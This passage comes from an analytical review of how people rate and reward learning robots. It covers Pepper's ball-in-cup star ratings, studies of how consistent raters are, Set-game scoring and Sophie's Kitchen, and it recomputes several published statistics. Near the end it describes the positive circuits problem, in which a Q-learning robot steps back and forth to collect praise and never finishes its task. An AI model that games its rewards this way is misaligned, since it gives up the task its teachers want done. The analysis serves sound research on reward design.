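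One of the three people with individual strategies reported giving one star every time to tell the robot to try something completely different. This would make sense as a message to a human pupil, but the robot's exploration narrowed on schedule regardless of the ratings, so the person saw smaller changes instead of the larger ones they wanted. The other two could not describe their strategies clearly.

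The ratings themselves show some habits that the interviews do not. Every participant gave five stars to every hit. Some kept the fifth star for hits alone, while others also gave it to misses, which leaves the optimiser unable to tell a hit from a near miss in the same batch. (In the later experiment by Hindemith and colleagues, many star raters began by giving high ratings to balls near the rim and reserved them for hits after the first success.)

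Some people rated globally, so their stars followed the measured distance throughout the session in coarser steps. Others rated locally, adjusting their standard as Pepper improved and continuing to use the whole range. The global raters would score better on a test of stability, but the local raters probably gave this optimiser more useful information, because late in the session a global rater has few distinct scores left to separate a batch of near misses.

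Several participants gave the same score many times within one batch. Vollmer and Hemion suggest that they may have been unable to see the differences between attempts. Participants may also have repeated scores deliberately, as with the person who gave only one-star ratings, or they may have been judging something other than distance.

### Stars and measured distances

The correlation between stars and measured distances averaged 0.72 across participants, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Vollmer and Hemion expected it to be highest in successful sessions, lower in those that converged prematurely, and lowest in unsuccessful ones. The three groups differed significantly in a rank-based test (p = 0.013), but in pairwise comparisons only the successful and unsuccessful sessions did.

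One of the published averages cannot be right. Vollmer and Hemion give 0.75 for the 17 successful sessions, 0.58 for the three unsuccessful ones and 0.045 for the six that converged prematurely. Together these would make an overall average of

(17 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.045 + 3 × 0.58) / 26 ≈ 0.57

and not 0.72. An average of about 0.70 for the premature group would fit. It would also fit the published ranks, which place that group well above the unsuccessful one. The rank test does not depend on the averages, so its result stands.

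If the uncorrected figure of 0.045 were right, the people whose robots got stuck would have been rating almost at random. The corrected figure of 0.70 means they rated nearly as accurately as the people whose robots learned the game. Four of these six people were the ones who compared each swing with the last. Checking their ratings against the cameras would have revealed little wrong, but the optimiser could not make good use of them.

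The failed learning may have lowered the correlation in the three unsuccessful sessions, because the swings stay more alike when Pepper doesn't learn. Suppose a person's rating errors stay the same size from session to session, and their correlation is 0.75 in a successful one. In a session where the quality of the swings varied only 63 per cent as much, it would be 0.58. The lower correlation therefore doesn't show that those three people were worse judges, and three sessions are too few to tell whether poor ratings caused the learning to fail or the reverse.

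(The published ranks add up only if all 26 people entered the test. That includes the person who reported giving one star every time, although a correlation with a constant score is undefined. Presumably that person gave a different score at least once.)

### What participants misunderstood about the learner

Many participants did not know at first how to judge the swings. Nine said they began by rating spontaneously and developed a strategy later, because they could not tell how much worse the swings might get or how much they would differ. Four said they were inconsistent at the beginning or started with too high a rating. Under the fixed schedule, the first two batches account for about a third of the total distance the mean can move in a session, so the optimiser takes its largest steps while participants are still working out what a three-star swing looks like.

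Participants also expected each rating to affect the next swing. Some tested this by giving a particular rating, or a sequence of ratings, and watching what Pepper did next. But the optimiser draws all ten swings of a batch before it uses any of their scores, so after nine out of ten ratings, any change in the next swing was random variation that participants could easily mistake for a response. The optimiser used these test ratings as if they were sincere judgments.

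People were also surprised when the robot missed after a hit, because they did not know that the optimiser averages over the batch. Vollmer and Hemion propose a button that would let the person move the mean straight to the successful swing and end the exploration. Such a button would carry a risk, because the robot's hardware adds some variation to every movement and a lucky hit may not repeat.

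Other participants had expected Pepper to try clearly different movements. Instead, they saw subtle changes around one swing, and some responded by giving a whole batch the same score. Another difficulty was that the optimiser escapes from some regions of its 150 numbers less easily than from others, and participants could not tell which regions these were by watching the robot move.

Most participants were content with the star scale, but several would also have liked to give spoken advice, such as "try more to the left". There is no obvious way to express a direction with a single score, but Vollmer and Hemion imagine a case in which someone does. Nine swings in a batch land the same distance to the left of the cup, and the tenth lands equally far to the right. The camera-based cost is the same for all ten, but a person might give the tenth swing more stars to show that the ball should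 go to the right.

This generous rating could help. Under the rank weights described earlier, the tenth swing would get about 46 per cent of the weight, and if the landing point changes in proportion to the numbers that define the swing, the new mean would land almost in the cup. With the cameras' identical costs, the new mean would on average still land to the left, at 80 per cent of the original distance. Under PI-BB's weights, the same generous rating would carry the mean past the cup to the other side. Yet the person's rating would count as an error in a correlation with measured distance.

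Vollmer and Hemion suggest telling users about the batches, and letting them make a trial run or teach the task twice so that they can correct their expectations. Beierling and Vollmer later gave users of their minigolf robot separate controls for what they might otherwise try to express through a score. Users could mark a movement as a guide for later attempts, return to an earlier movement, or change how much the robot explored. The exploration control could have helped the participant who gave Pepper only one-star ratings.

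### Do novices naturally rate in a way that works?

Vollmer and Hemion conclude that inexperienced users "naturally tend to apply a working rating strategy", and that the robot then learns about as well as it does from the cameras. The first conclusion fairly describes what most participants did. Fifteen of 26 reported the strategy that suited the optimiser, and 17 taught the skill successfully. With so small a sample, however, the success rate among similar people could be between about 46 and 81 per cent. "Naturally" is also a little strong, because nine people said they had found their strategy only during the session.

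The comparison with the cameras is weaker. A p-value of 0.221 means that a gap of this size would often arise by chance if users and cameras taught equally well, but it does not show that they do. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a statistical guide for biologists, explains that a p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but never for it, and reports that around half of scientific papers get this wrong. Vollmer and Hemion correctly report that the tests showed no significant differences, but their conclusion that the stars seem to work as well as the cameras goes further than the tests justify.

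A confidence interval gives a better idea of what the sessions can tell. The final swing was a hit in 12 of 15 camera sessions and 16 of 26 user sessions, a gap of 18.5 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 15 + 0.615 × 0.385 / 26) ≈ 0.141

or 14.1 points. The 95 per cent interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from about −9 to +46 points. Newcombe's method, which is better suited to small samples, gives roughly −11 to +41. The results are thus compatible with users who teach somewhat better than the cameras, and also with users who fail far more often.

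A researcher can use an equivalence test to show that two methods are practically equal. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives a practical introduction. The researcher first decides on the smallest difference that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out differences of that size or larger. At the usual 5 per cent level, this means checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies inside the chosen limits. Here that interval runs from about −5 to +42 points, so users and cameras could be called equivalent only if a loss of 42 points were unimportant. The experiment was too small to settle the question. If the true gap were 18.5 points, a study of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time, and detecting it four times in five would take roughly 90 sessions of each kind.

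Vollmer and Hemion reply, with good reason, that the untrained users were competing against a highly tuned measure. A household robot would not have the equipment for such a measure, and it may not learn the game at all unless its owner rates its swings. Compared with that, success in 17 of 26 sessions is impressive.

The cameras also misjudged balls that bounced off the rim, whereas a person hears the ball hit the rim and tends to give a high score. Such bounces become frequent towards the end of learning, especially with a smaller cup, and Vollmer and Hemion speculate that untrained users would then do better than the cost function. They had also begun to study expert teachers, who they say outperform the cameras, though they give no figures. If that holds up, the five-star scale is not what limits learning.

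The users succeeded partly because the experimenters adjusted the starting swing, the width and decay of the exploration, and the stiffness of the arm by hand so that the robot could learn within a reasonable time. The experimenters also chose a cup large enough to keep the final fine-tuning short. The same choices helped the robot learn from the cameras, so the comparison is still fair, but an owner at home would need someone to make such choices for each new skill.

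The robot's progress may also have affected how participants described their strategies, because they were interviewed after all 82 movements, when they knew how the session had gone. Someone who had watched the ball get closer and closer to the cup had good reason to say that they rated distance, while someone whose robot repeated the same miss for ten minutes may have remembered their ratings as muddled, whatever they did at the start. Vollmer and Hemion do not report whether the people who sorted the interview answers into categories knew the outcomes.

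Knowing whether they succeeded or failed can change what people report about their own methods. In *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection*, Grinschgl, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2020) gave some of their 159 student participants false feedback on three memory tests, telling them that they were below or above average. The students then copied a colour pattern on a tablet and could either memorise it or rely on the display. Those told they were below average later reported relying more on the display than those told they were above average, although the feedback had not affected what they actually did. Copying a pattern is very different from teaching a robot, so this shows only that such an effect is possible.

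The records from the Pepper sessions could provide a stronger test. A researcher could identify each person's strategy from the stars in the first batch or two, before the outcome was known, and check whether it predicted success. Vollmer and Hemion do not do this, though they show a typical session for each kind of outcome, and these sessions fit the reported strategies. Their account is still plausible, because the way the optimiser works gives independent reasons to expect rating by distance to succeed and comparing successive swings to fail.

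Perhaps the most serious limit on the claim is that people can easily tell what to rate in ball-in-cup. Anyone can see how far the ball is from the cup, and nearer is nearly always better. Vollmer and Hemion suggest that a simple rating interface could also work for skills such as pancake flipping, dart throwing and one-armed drumming, but acknowledge that this needs further study. Dart throwing resembles ball-in-cup, but a drummer can have good rhythm and poor volume, and two listeners may reasonably disagree about which matters more.

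Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, examined a task of that kind. In the card game Set, a player must find three cards that are either all alike or all different in each of four features: number, shape, colour and fill. A robot made pre-planned attempts at this, and 36 people scored each attempt from 1 to 10. A wrong answer could still include one or two correct cards, or satisfy the rule for some of the features. Nine participants gave weight only to the correct cards, seven only to the features, and twenty to both. Each participant was quite consistent. A simple formula with these two inputs accounted on average for 84 per cent of the variation in a person's scores.

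Georgiou and colleagues did the training in simulation, not during the robot sessions. They used each person's formula to score millions of simulated attempts and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. On new boards, the networks found the solution 63 per cent of the time on average, with individual networks ranging from 3 to 100 per cent. Part of this spread may come from the formulas, which smooth over the jump to nearly ten points that most people awarded for a correct answer. Random noise in the scores cannot explain it, because a formula always gives the same attempt the same score.

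## Measurements of how steady one person's ratings are and how far people differ

Nobody in the Pepper sessions rated the same swing twice, so the sessions cannot show how much random error real ratings contain. Measuring that error requires recordings that people rate more than once without recognising them. Yu and colleagues designed a study around this idea.

Researchers filmed a humanoid robot trying to reach and press a green button, then cut the film into 100 three-second clips, each showing a single movement (left, right, forwards, backwards or down). In order, the clips showed six attempts by the partly trained robot, three successful and three failed. Ninety people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, watched all 100 clips and then, without being warned, watched the same 100 again. Half rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half rated it with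 a number from 0 to 10. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition. Participants took about half an hour on average to rate the 200 clips, so they saw each clip again after roughly fifteen minutes.

People with the two buttons gave the same answer both times for 76.3 per cent of the clips on average. People with the scale repeated their exact score for only 25.2 per cent. Their two scores were within one point of each other for 58.2 per cent of the clips and within two points for 77.7 per cent, which is no longer significantly different from the figure for the buttons. Yu and colleagues conclude that ratings on a scale are less consistent than good/bad judgments only if small mismatches count as inconsistent.

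These percentages also allow a rough estimate of the rating error. If the difference between a clip's two scores is random and follows a bell curve, the share of exact matches implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 points for the error in a single score. The share within one point implies 1.3, and the share within two points implies 1.5. The three estimates would agree if the bell curve were right, so their rise suggests that large errors are more common than it allows, perhaps because a few people clicked carelessly or because everyone occasionally misread a clip. More than a fifth of the pairs were at least three points apart. For the buttons, a similar calculation suggests that people pressed the opposite of their usual answer about 14 per cent of the time, if all clips were equally hard to judge.

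### How much of the agreement is chance

Two random presses of a good/bad button match half the time, while two random choices from eleven numbers rarely do. The raw percentages therefore favour the buttons. The simplest correction that James describes is Bennett's S, which assumes that people use all k categories equally often:

S = 1 − k(1 − P_o) / (k − 1)

This is the earlier kappa formula with an expected agreement of 1/k. It covers only exact matches, but the same reasoning extends to near matches. Two scores from 0 to 10 can form 121 pairs. The scores are equal in 11 of these pairs, at most one point apart in 31, and at most two points apart in 49.

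| Type of match | Observed | Expected by chance | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good/bad buttons | 76.3% | 50% | 0.53 |
| Scale, exact | 25.2% | 9.1% | 0.18 |
| Scale, within one point | 58.2% | 25.6% | 0.44 |
| Scale, within two points | 77.7% | 40.5% | 0.63 |

After the correction, the scale comes out ahead of the buttons if answers within two points count as matches. But the correction is reliable only if people use the whole scale evenly, and few do. Someone who pressed "good" for a random 86 per cent of the clips would match their own earlier answers about 76 per cent of the time. Someone who chose at random among the five numbers from 4 to 8 would match exactly 20 per cent of the time, within one point 52 per cent of the time and within two points 76 per cent of the time. With only four neighbouring numbers, those rates would be 25, 62.5 and 87.5 per cent. The study's averages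 are worryingly close to these chance rates.

Most participants probably did not rate at random. Yu and colleagues plotted every score as a coloured cell and saw agreement both between the two sessions and between people. But the published percentages are not enough to work out how much of that agreement exceeds chance. That requires a measure that uses each person's own distribution of scores. Cohen's kappa does this for the buttons. For ordered scales, James recommends weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near matches and so avoids the need to choose a tolerance. Yu and colleagues report neither, although both could be computed from their data.

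They checked whether the scale's extra variation made it less useful for learning. For each clip, they calculated the quantities that TAMER, policy shaping and COACH try to estimate from human feedback, and correlated these with people's ratings. The correlations did not differ significantly between the buttons and the scale for any of the three algorithms (p = 0.97, 0.75 and 0.81). These results give no sign that the scale's low rate of exact matches makes it less informative, though they do not prove that the two work equally well.

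Repeated ratings are rare outside robotics too. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the most widely used datasets of human feedback on language models lack the repeated items needed to measure stability. One exception is PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot responses, in which some people happened to score the same response to the same prompt more than once. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. In another case, a person scored a failed response 1 and 47, and the higher score suggests careless reading. The paper attributes only one of the cases it examined to a real change in preference.

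In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If both responses are equally likely to win, chance alone gives 50 per cent agreement, and the agreement corrected for chance is 0.36. Answers were least stable where people had called one response only "slightly better", as the Boltzmann model described earlier predicts for options that are close in value. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgments.

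### Changes of standard during a session

Mismatches between two viewings can come from random noise or from drift. To look for drift, Yu and colleagues compared each person's average in the two sessions. They counted a shift if the average moved by more than half a point on the scale, or if the share of "good" presses moved by more than five percentage points. By this measure, 41 of the 45 people who used the scale shifted (25 upwards), as did 33 of the 45 who used the buttons (23 upwards).

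The five-point threshold for a shift in button ratings is rather low. If about 24 of every 100 presses change at random, the share of "good" presses will move by more than that for about 30 per cent of people whose standard stays the same. Random error would shift ratings on the scale by half a point for only one or two per cent of such people. So most of the shifts on the scale are probably real, while perhaps a third or more of the shifts with the buttons are noise.

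Yu and colleagues got lower numbers with a stricter test, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all of a person's scores together and checks whether those from one session tend to rank higher. After correction for the number of tests, ratings had changed significantly for 15 of the 45 people using the buttons and 27 of the 45 using the scale. The test detects drift in the general level of ratings but not random noise, because it ignores which score belongs to which clip. Someone who shuffled the same scores among the clips the second time would show no change, while someone who added one point to every clip would show a large one.

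Part of the gap between 15 and 27 people may be statistical. If people's impressions follow a bell curve, splitting them at the middle into good and bad discards about 36 per cent of the information about a shift, so the same drift is harder to detect when people rate with two buttons. Such drift matters more for TAMER than for an optimiser that only compares swings within a batch.

What people have just seen can also change their standard. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes a study in which each person assessed two robots, one of them made to look cute. The robot people saw first got a better overall rating on average (3.86 against 3.35). For cuteness, the cute robot scored 3.71 and the normal one 3.14 when seen first, but 4.29 and 2.43 when seen second, so the gap grew from about 0.6 to 1.9 points. People seem to have judged the second robot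 against the first. However, the cuteness averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that each group had only seven people, and differences of this size could be chance.

Some teachers change their standard on purpose. In *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024), one participant reported tolerating wrong moves at first so that the robot could explore, and criticising it more once it had improved. This participant would score lower on a test of stability, although many human teachers also become stricter as a learner improves.

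Mistakes by the robot also change the kind of feedback people want to give. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed 62 online participants six videos of a robot arm preparing a salad, four of which included a mistake. One group could press "good" or "bad" or give an instruction such as "move to left", while the other typed comments freely. Both groups marked the part of the video they meant. When the robot made a mistake, the first group gave instructions more often, marked a shorter part of the video and took longer. The second group wrote more about mistakes and marked somewhat shorter parts, but did not take significantly longer.

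People used the "bad" button more for the worst mistake, when the arm put dishwasher pods in the salad, than for the other mistakes. One person said the problem was less about movement than "like not knowing a concept". Others encouraged the robot after a failure, with comments such as "you'll get it next time". If these people could give only star ratings, their sympathy might well lead them to rate a failed attempt higher. The study used prerecorded videos, so it cannot show how people's feedback changes as a robot learns from it.

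*REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) contains two datasets of people's reactions to a robot over a longer session. In the first, 72 people each played six games of Space Invaders alongside Nao, a small humanoid robot, and gave it feedback through the keyboard. In the second, a robot called Shutter took six photographs of each of 40 people and performed four actions before each photograph, such as telling a joke or changing its pose. Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues, who originally collected the photography data, had people watch videos of their own session and rate each of the robot's actions separately for photography skill, social appropriateness and entertainment value. With a single rating, people would have to decide how much being entertaining makes up for poor photography.

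Candon and colleagues measured expressiveness by using a program to estimate the activity of people's facial muscles from video, then adding it up. In the photography sessions, expressiveness declined slightly over the 24 actions, although it rose within each series of four. In the game, people reacted more strongly when Nao came over to help in the third and fourth games than in the fifth and sixth. This comparison is less clear because Nao came over three times per game in the earlier games but only once in the later ones, after finishing its own side. People were also less expressive at the last visit of the fourth game than at the first visit of the third, which is a better comparison.

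A robot that judged approval from people's faces would therefore tend to underestimate it later in a session. Candon and colleagues do not analyse whether people's explicit ratings fade in the same way, but their datasets contain both kinds of feedback, so other researchers could test this.

### Differences between people

Yu and colleagues also tested each participant's ratings against those of the other 44 people in the same group. On average, participants who used the buttons differed significantly from 58.1 per cent of the others in their group, and those who used the scale differed significantly from 84.4 per cent.

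The difference found in 84 per cent of pairs shows that people use a scale very differently, but not how often they disagree about what the robot did well. Yu and colleagues used the rank-sum test here too, which compares how often people use high and low scores and ignores which clips get them. In the invented table at the beginning, Ruth and Fay give the same four scores to the swings in opposite order, so this test would find no difference between them. Over enough swings, it would find a clear difference between Ruth and Omar, who agree completely about which swings are better. Correlations between people's scores for the same clips would be a better measure of disagreement about the robot.

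Huang, Aronson and Short broke such differences down into five dimensions to give researchers more realistic simulated teachers for testing algorithms. The usual simulated teacher responds at once, to everything, and without error. They changed one dimension at a time in a simulated teacher that trained a program to drive a taxi around a small grid. Then they measured the same dimensions in 22 people who pressed buttons to praise or criticise a robot arm as it tried to catch a small rolling robot under a cup. Finally, these people used sliders to make a simulated teacher behave as they thought they had behaved. The last column gives the rank correlation between the measured and self-reported values.

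| Dimension | Definition | Effect on the simulated learner | Measured against self-reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of actions that get feedback | Slower learning when low | not tested |
| Delay | Time from the start of an action to the feedback | Slower learning when long | −0.15 |
| Strictness | How good an action must be to earn praise | Failure to learn when very low | −0.01 |
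| Bias | Praise beyond the share of best possible actions | Little, except with praise only | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | Share of actions with the same feedback as an ideal teacher's | Slower learning when low | 0.33 |

The 22 people differed more in frequency, delay and accuracy than in strictness and bias. About half of them left some actions without feedback. Most scored between 50 and 70 per cent for strictness, and Huang and colleagues take this to mean that people are more lenient than an ideal teacher. Their formula makes this doubtful. Each action has a rank r from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and

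strictness = ½ × (average r of praised actions + average of 1 − r for criticised actions)

If a robot uses five actions equally often, with ranks 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a very strict teacher who praises only the best action scores ½ × (1 + 0.625), or about 0.81. A very lenient teacher who criticises only the worst gets the same score, ½ × (0.625 + 1). Someone who presses the buttons at random scores 0.5. As printed, the formula measures how well a person distinguishes good actions from bad ones, so a value between 0.5 and 0.7 may reflect mistakes rather than leniency. The result for the simulated learner doesn't have this problem, because the researchers directly controlled which actions the teacher accepted.

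The last column matters for every study that asks people how they rated. Participants judged their own bias fairly well, but the correlations for the other three dimensions were not significant. Eight of the 22 put their accuracy at 99 per cent or higher. With so few people, the true correlation for accuracy could be anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.66, so people may have some idea of how accurate they are. These results are still another reason for caution about the strategies that Vollmer and Hemion's participants described in interviews. People may find it easier to say what they looked at than to put a number on their strictness, but nobody has checked this for the Pepper sessions.

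Children can be accurate teachers when the right answer is clear. Tarakli's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Teachable Robots for Education*, describes a study with 53 children aged eight and nine at a British primary school. In one task, a small humanoid robot chose the French word for a body part from three options. In the other, it sorted French nouns into masculine, feminine and plural. The child pressed a button to tell the robot whether its answer was correct. Each child taught the robot one task and practised the other alone on a tablet. The children had tried out the feedback buttons a week earlier and had a lesson on the material two days before, and they could open a help panel at any time.

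The children's feedback was correct 89 per cent of the time on average for vocabulary and 74 per cent for grammar. Children differed widely, with standard deviations of 13 and 29 percentage points. Each child judged only 15 answers, so chance alone would have produced standard deviations of about 8 and 11 points even if all the children had been equally good. Removing that variance leaves standard deviations of about 10 points for vocabulary and 27 for grammar, so on grammar, the harder task, some children must have been excellent teachers and others little better than random guessing.

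In the vocabulary task, the children's median time per answer also fell from 12.6 seconds in the first five rounds to 9.3 in the last five, and they almost stopped using the help panel. Neither change occurred in the grammar task. Tarakli sees the changes in the vocabulary task as a sign of growing confidence. The robot may also have become easier to judge, if its later answers were more often right.

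An average accuracy does not show which mistakes a child made, and this can matter a great deal to the robot. Tarakli's robot kept a value Q for each possible answer, starting at zero, and always chose the answer with the highest value. After each judgment, it updated the value by the rule

Q_new = Q + α(h − Q)

where h is +1 for "correct" and −1 for "incorrect", and α is the learning rate. Suppose that a child wrongly rejects the right French word. Its value falls to −α, while the two wrong words are still at zero, so the robot has to try both of them before it returns to the right one. With 15 rounds and five words, each word comes up about three times, and the session would be over by then. If the child instead wrongly accepts a wrong word, its value rises to α and the robot repeats it the next time. One proper rejection then brings the value down to −α², just below zero, and the robot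 moves on. In this system, a single unjust rejection costs more than a single unjust acceptance.

### Steady rules that teach well or badly

The children's errors were easy to identify because each French word was right or wrong. When attempts deserve partial credit, people can each rate consistently and still teach very different things. Georgiou and colleagues' experiment with the card game Set shows this most clearly.

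On this board, cards A, C and D form the solution, but the robot picks A, B and C. The first measure of quality, c, is the number of picked cards that belong to the solution, which is 2 here. The second measure, f, counts how many of the four features obey the rule that all three cards must be alike or all different. The three cards have different numbers of symbols, which is allowed, but in shape, colour and fill two cards match and one differs, so f is 1. A person who looks only at correct cards might score the attempt as 1 + 3c, which gives 7 out of 10, while a person who looks only at features might use 1 + 2.25f, which gives about 3. For an attempt with no correct cards but three valid features, the first person would give 1 and the second about 8. Both would give the solution a 10, and their other scores could differ this much even if neither made a mistake in applying their rule.

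The linear formulas in c and f described earlier accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in a person's scores on average, and for 61 to 98 per cent depending on the person. These figures may make people look somewhat steadier in giving partial credit than they were. Each person scored eight correct attempts, which averaged 9.87 points, and 26 failures, which averaged 4.20. Based on the published averages and spreads, this difference alone accounts for about 57 per cent of the variation across all scores. Fitting the formulas only to the failures would be a harder test. The data would also allow a direct check of whether people gave the same score to the same kind of failure, because the robot repeated some kinds on different boards. For example, it chose three cards with c = 0 and f = 0 five times.

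The split between people who weighed only the cards, only the features or both is also less sharp than it sounds, because it depends on which weights were statistically significant. With 34 scores per person, a small but real weight can easily fail to reach significance. Still, people's explanations in interviews matched the formulas.

Georgiou and colleagues trained a neural network on each person's formula, using smaller boards of eight cards, which allow 56 choices of three. A random guess is right 1.8 per cent of the time, and the worst network, at 3.2 per cent, had learned almost nothing from ten million scored examples. The networks' average accuracy was 63 per cent, with a standard deviation of 41 points. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible for that average, about 48 points, so most networks must have either learned the game well or hardly learned it at all.

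The formulas were perfectly consistent, and all gave the solution their highest score as long as neither weight was negative, so the differences must come from how easily a network can learn each formula. A plausible explanation, which Georgiou and colleagues do not test, is that the two measures require different knowledge. A network can work out the number of valid features from the three chosen cards alone. To count how many of those cards belong to the solution, it must first find the solution among all the cards on the board, which is the problem it is supposed to learn. If this is right, a teacher who gives credit for valid features teaches the rules of the game step by step, whereas hints about correct cards make sense only to someone who already knows the answer. The size of the weights may also matter, because a network with small prediction errors can still confuse the solution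 with a near miss if the formula gives them almost the same score.

Technical knowledge did not clearly help. The networks of the 12 people who knew machine learning well or fairly well did not differ significantly from those of the other 24 (p = 0.13), and neither familiarity with artificial intelligence nor experience with Set made a significant difference. The groups are too small to rule out an effect. When people were grouped by knowledge of machine learning, one group's networks did better in about 65 per cent of possible pairings, which would be a useful advantage if it were real. But if the explanation above is correct, there is no strong reason to expect experts to do better, because the choice between cards and features looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't thought about what information the network receives.

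People in this experiment probably rated more consistently than they would when teaching a robot at home. They knew that the robot would not change during the session, so they had no reason to become stricter as it improved or to test how it responded to a particular score. The formulas then removed the remaining noise. Training on people's actual scores would be harder if those scores were about as noisy as the ones in Yu and colleagues' study, and nobody has measured whether the formulas that taught best would still do so with that much noise.

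## Experiments on what people mean by a reward

The people who taught Pepper scored finished attempts, as did the card players in Georgiou and colleagues' study. Many other robots learn step by step. A person can reward any single action during the task, and the algorithm uses each reward to revise the value of that action and of the actions that led up to it.

In the usual description, the robot is in some state, such as a position in a room. It takes an action, moves to another state and receives a reward r. The value of an action, Q, is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. In this total, a reward t steps in the future counts for only γ^t of its size, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 a reward counts the same however late it comes. Q-learning, a standard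 algorithm of this type, corrects its estimate after every action:

Q_new = Q + α(r + γ max Q′ − Q)

The robot in Tarakli's language lessons used the same rule with γ = 0 (α is again the learning rate). The new quantity, max Q′, is the highest value of any action in the state the robot has just reached. It lets rewards spread back to earlier actions, so an action that nobody has rewarded can gain a high value because it leads to a state where rewards are available. This works as long as the teacher's rewards refer to what the robot has just done and add up to a sensible measure of success.

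### Rewards for what the robot should do next

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested this with Sophie's Kitchen, a video game in which a simulated robot, Sophie, has to learn to bake a cake by mixing flour and eggs in a bowl, moving the batter to a tray and putting the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states with two to seven actions in each, and Sophie learned by Q-learning with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. Eighteen people trained Sophie by dragging the mouse up or down to send rewards between −1 and 1 at any moment. They could not give orders, but they could click on an object to show that a reward was about that object. The program treated these rewards like any others, but the researchers recorded the clicks to find out what people meant.

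Seventeen of the 18 participants taught Sophie the task. Participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so they were not typical untrained users. Some of them may well have known how such a learner works.

Fifteen of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, before Sophie had used it. Thomaz and colleagues argue that such a reward can only be guidance, roughly "pick this up next". Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the last object Sophie had used, and many said in interviews they had tried to point out the next one. The interface may have encouraged this, since clicking on an object is an obvious way to point at it. Others said they had not understood what the object rewards meant to Sophie.

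Q-learning cannot use this kind of guidance. Suppose Sophie has just turned to the shelf and the person sends +1 for the empty bowl. If all values start at zero, Q-learning raises the value of turning to the shelf to 0.3 and leaves the value of picking up the bowl at zero. If Sophie later turns away from the shelf, that action gains value too (0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07), because turning back is now worth 0.3. The person wanted Sophie to pick up the bowl, but turning away now has a higher value than picking it up, unless the program treats so small a difference as a tie.

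On average, 69.8 per cent of people's rewards were positive. Most participants already gave mostly positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so Sophie's progress does not explain this. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, and several participants said they thought it would learn better from praise. The researchers also suggest that people may have felt ignored and given up on punishment because Sophie did not stop or undo anything after a negative reward.

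The number of rewards per action, which averaged 0.77, rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had also expected it to fall. In interviews, people said they had realised at some point that their feedback was helping even though Sophie showed no immediate response. (Some of the people who taught Pepper ball-in-cup also expected an immediate effect.) But Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones, so people gave more feedback only after the time when it would have helped most.

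In follow-up work, Thomaz and Breazeal gave teachers a separate channel for guidance, so they could suggest actions as well as reward them. A suggestion helps the robot choose its next action, while a reward changes the value of an action it has already taken. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) count this among the projects in which human reward improved learning in some respect over the reward built into the task. That comparison does not separate the benefit of the suggestions from that of the rewards.

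### How praise can keep a robot from finishing

Generous praise can do more damage to a step-by-step learner than misplaced guidance. Suppose a robot stands one step from its goal, and reaching the goal earns +1 and ends the attempt. Its teacher also gives +1 for every other step towards the goal. The robot can finish now, or it can step back, step forward again for another +1, and repeat this for ever. If the teacher gives p for a step back, the endless loop is worth

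(p + γ) / (1 − γ²)

The table compares this with the value of finishing, which is always 1.

| Discount factor | Loop if a step back earns −1 | Loop if it earns −0.5 | Loop if it earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.57 | 0.57 | 1.71 |
| 0.9 | −0.53 | 2.11 | 4.74 |
| 0.99 | −0.50 | 24.6 | 49.7 |

If a teacher punishes steps back as strongly as they praise steps forward, the robot finishes the task at every discount factor γ. With half that punishment, it stops finishing once γ exceeds about 0.82. With no punishment, it gets stuck above 0.62, a range that includes the 0.75 used for Sophie. Raising the reward at the goal to ten points would prevent this at γ = 0.9 but not at 0.99, and at γ = 1 no finite reward is enough if a loop earns anything at all.

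Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. In their 2012 paper, they added up the rewards that 46 people had given to two earlier learners, one that played Tetris and one that drove a simulated car. For 45 of the 46, the praise outweighed the punishment. They were also the first to point out that earlier projects had used low discount factors for human reward, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas designers who write the reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. One project used 0.99, but with steps of five milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for only 13 per cent of its full value.

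Their own algorithm, TAMER, uses γ = 0. It fits a model that predicts how much reward a person would give for each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Because people react with a delay, TAMER spreads each reward over several recent actions. A TAMER robot has no reason to step back to collect praise later. But the person has to teach the right action everywhere, since the model contains no goal that the robot could plan towards if someone blocked its usual path.

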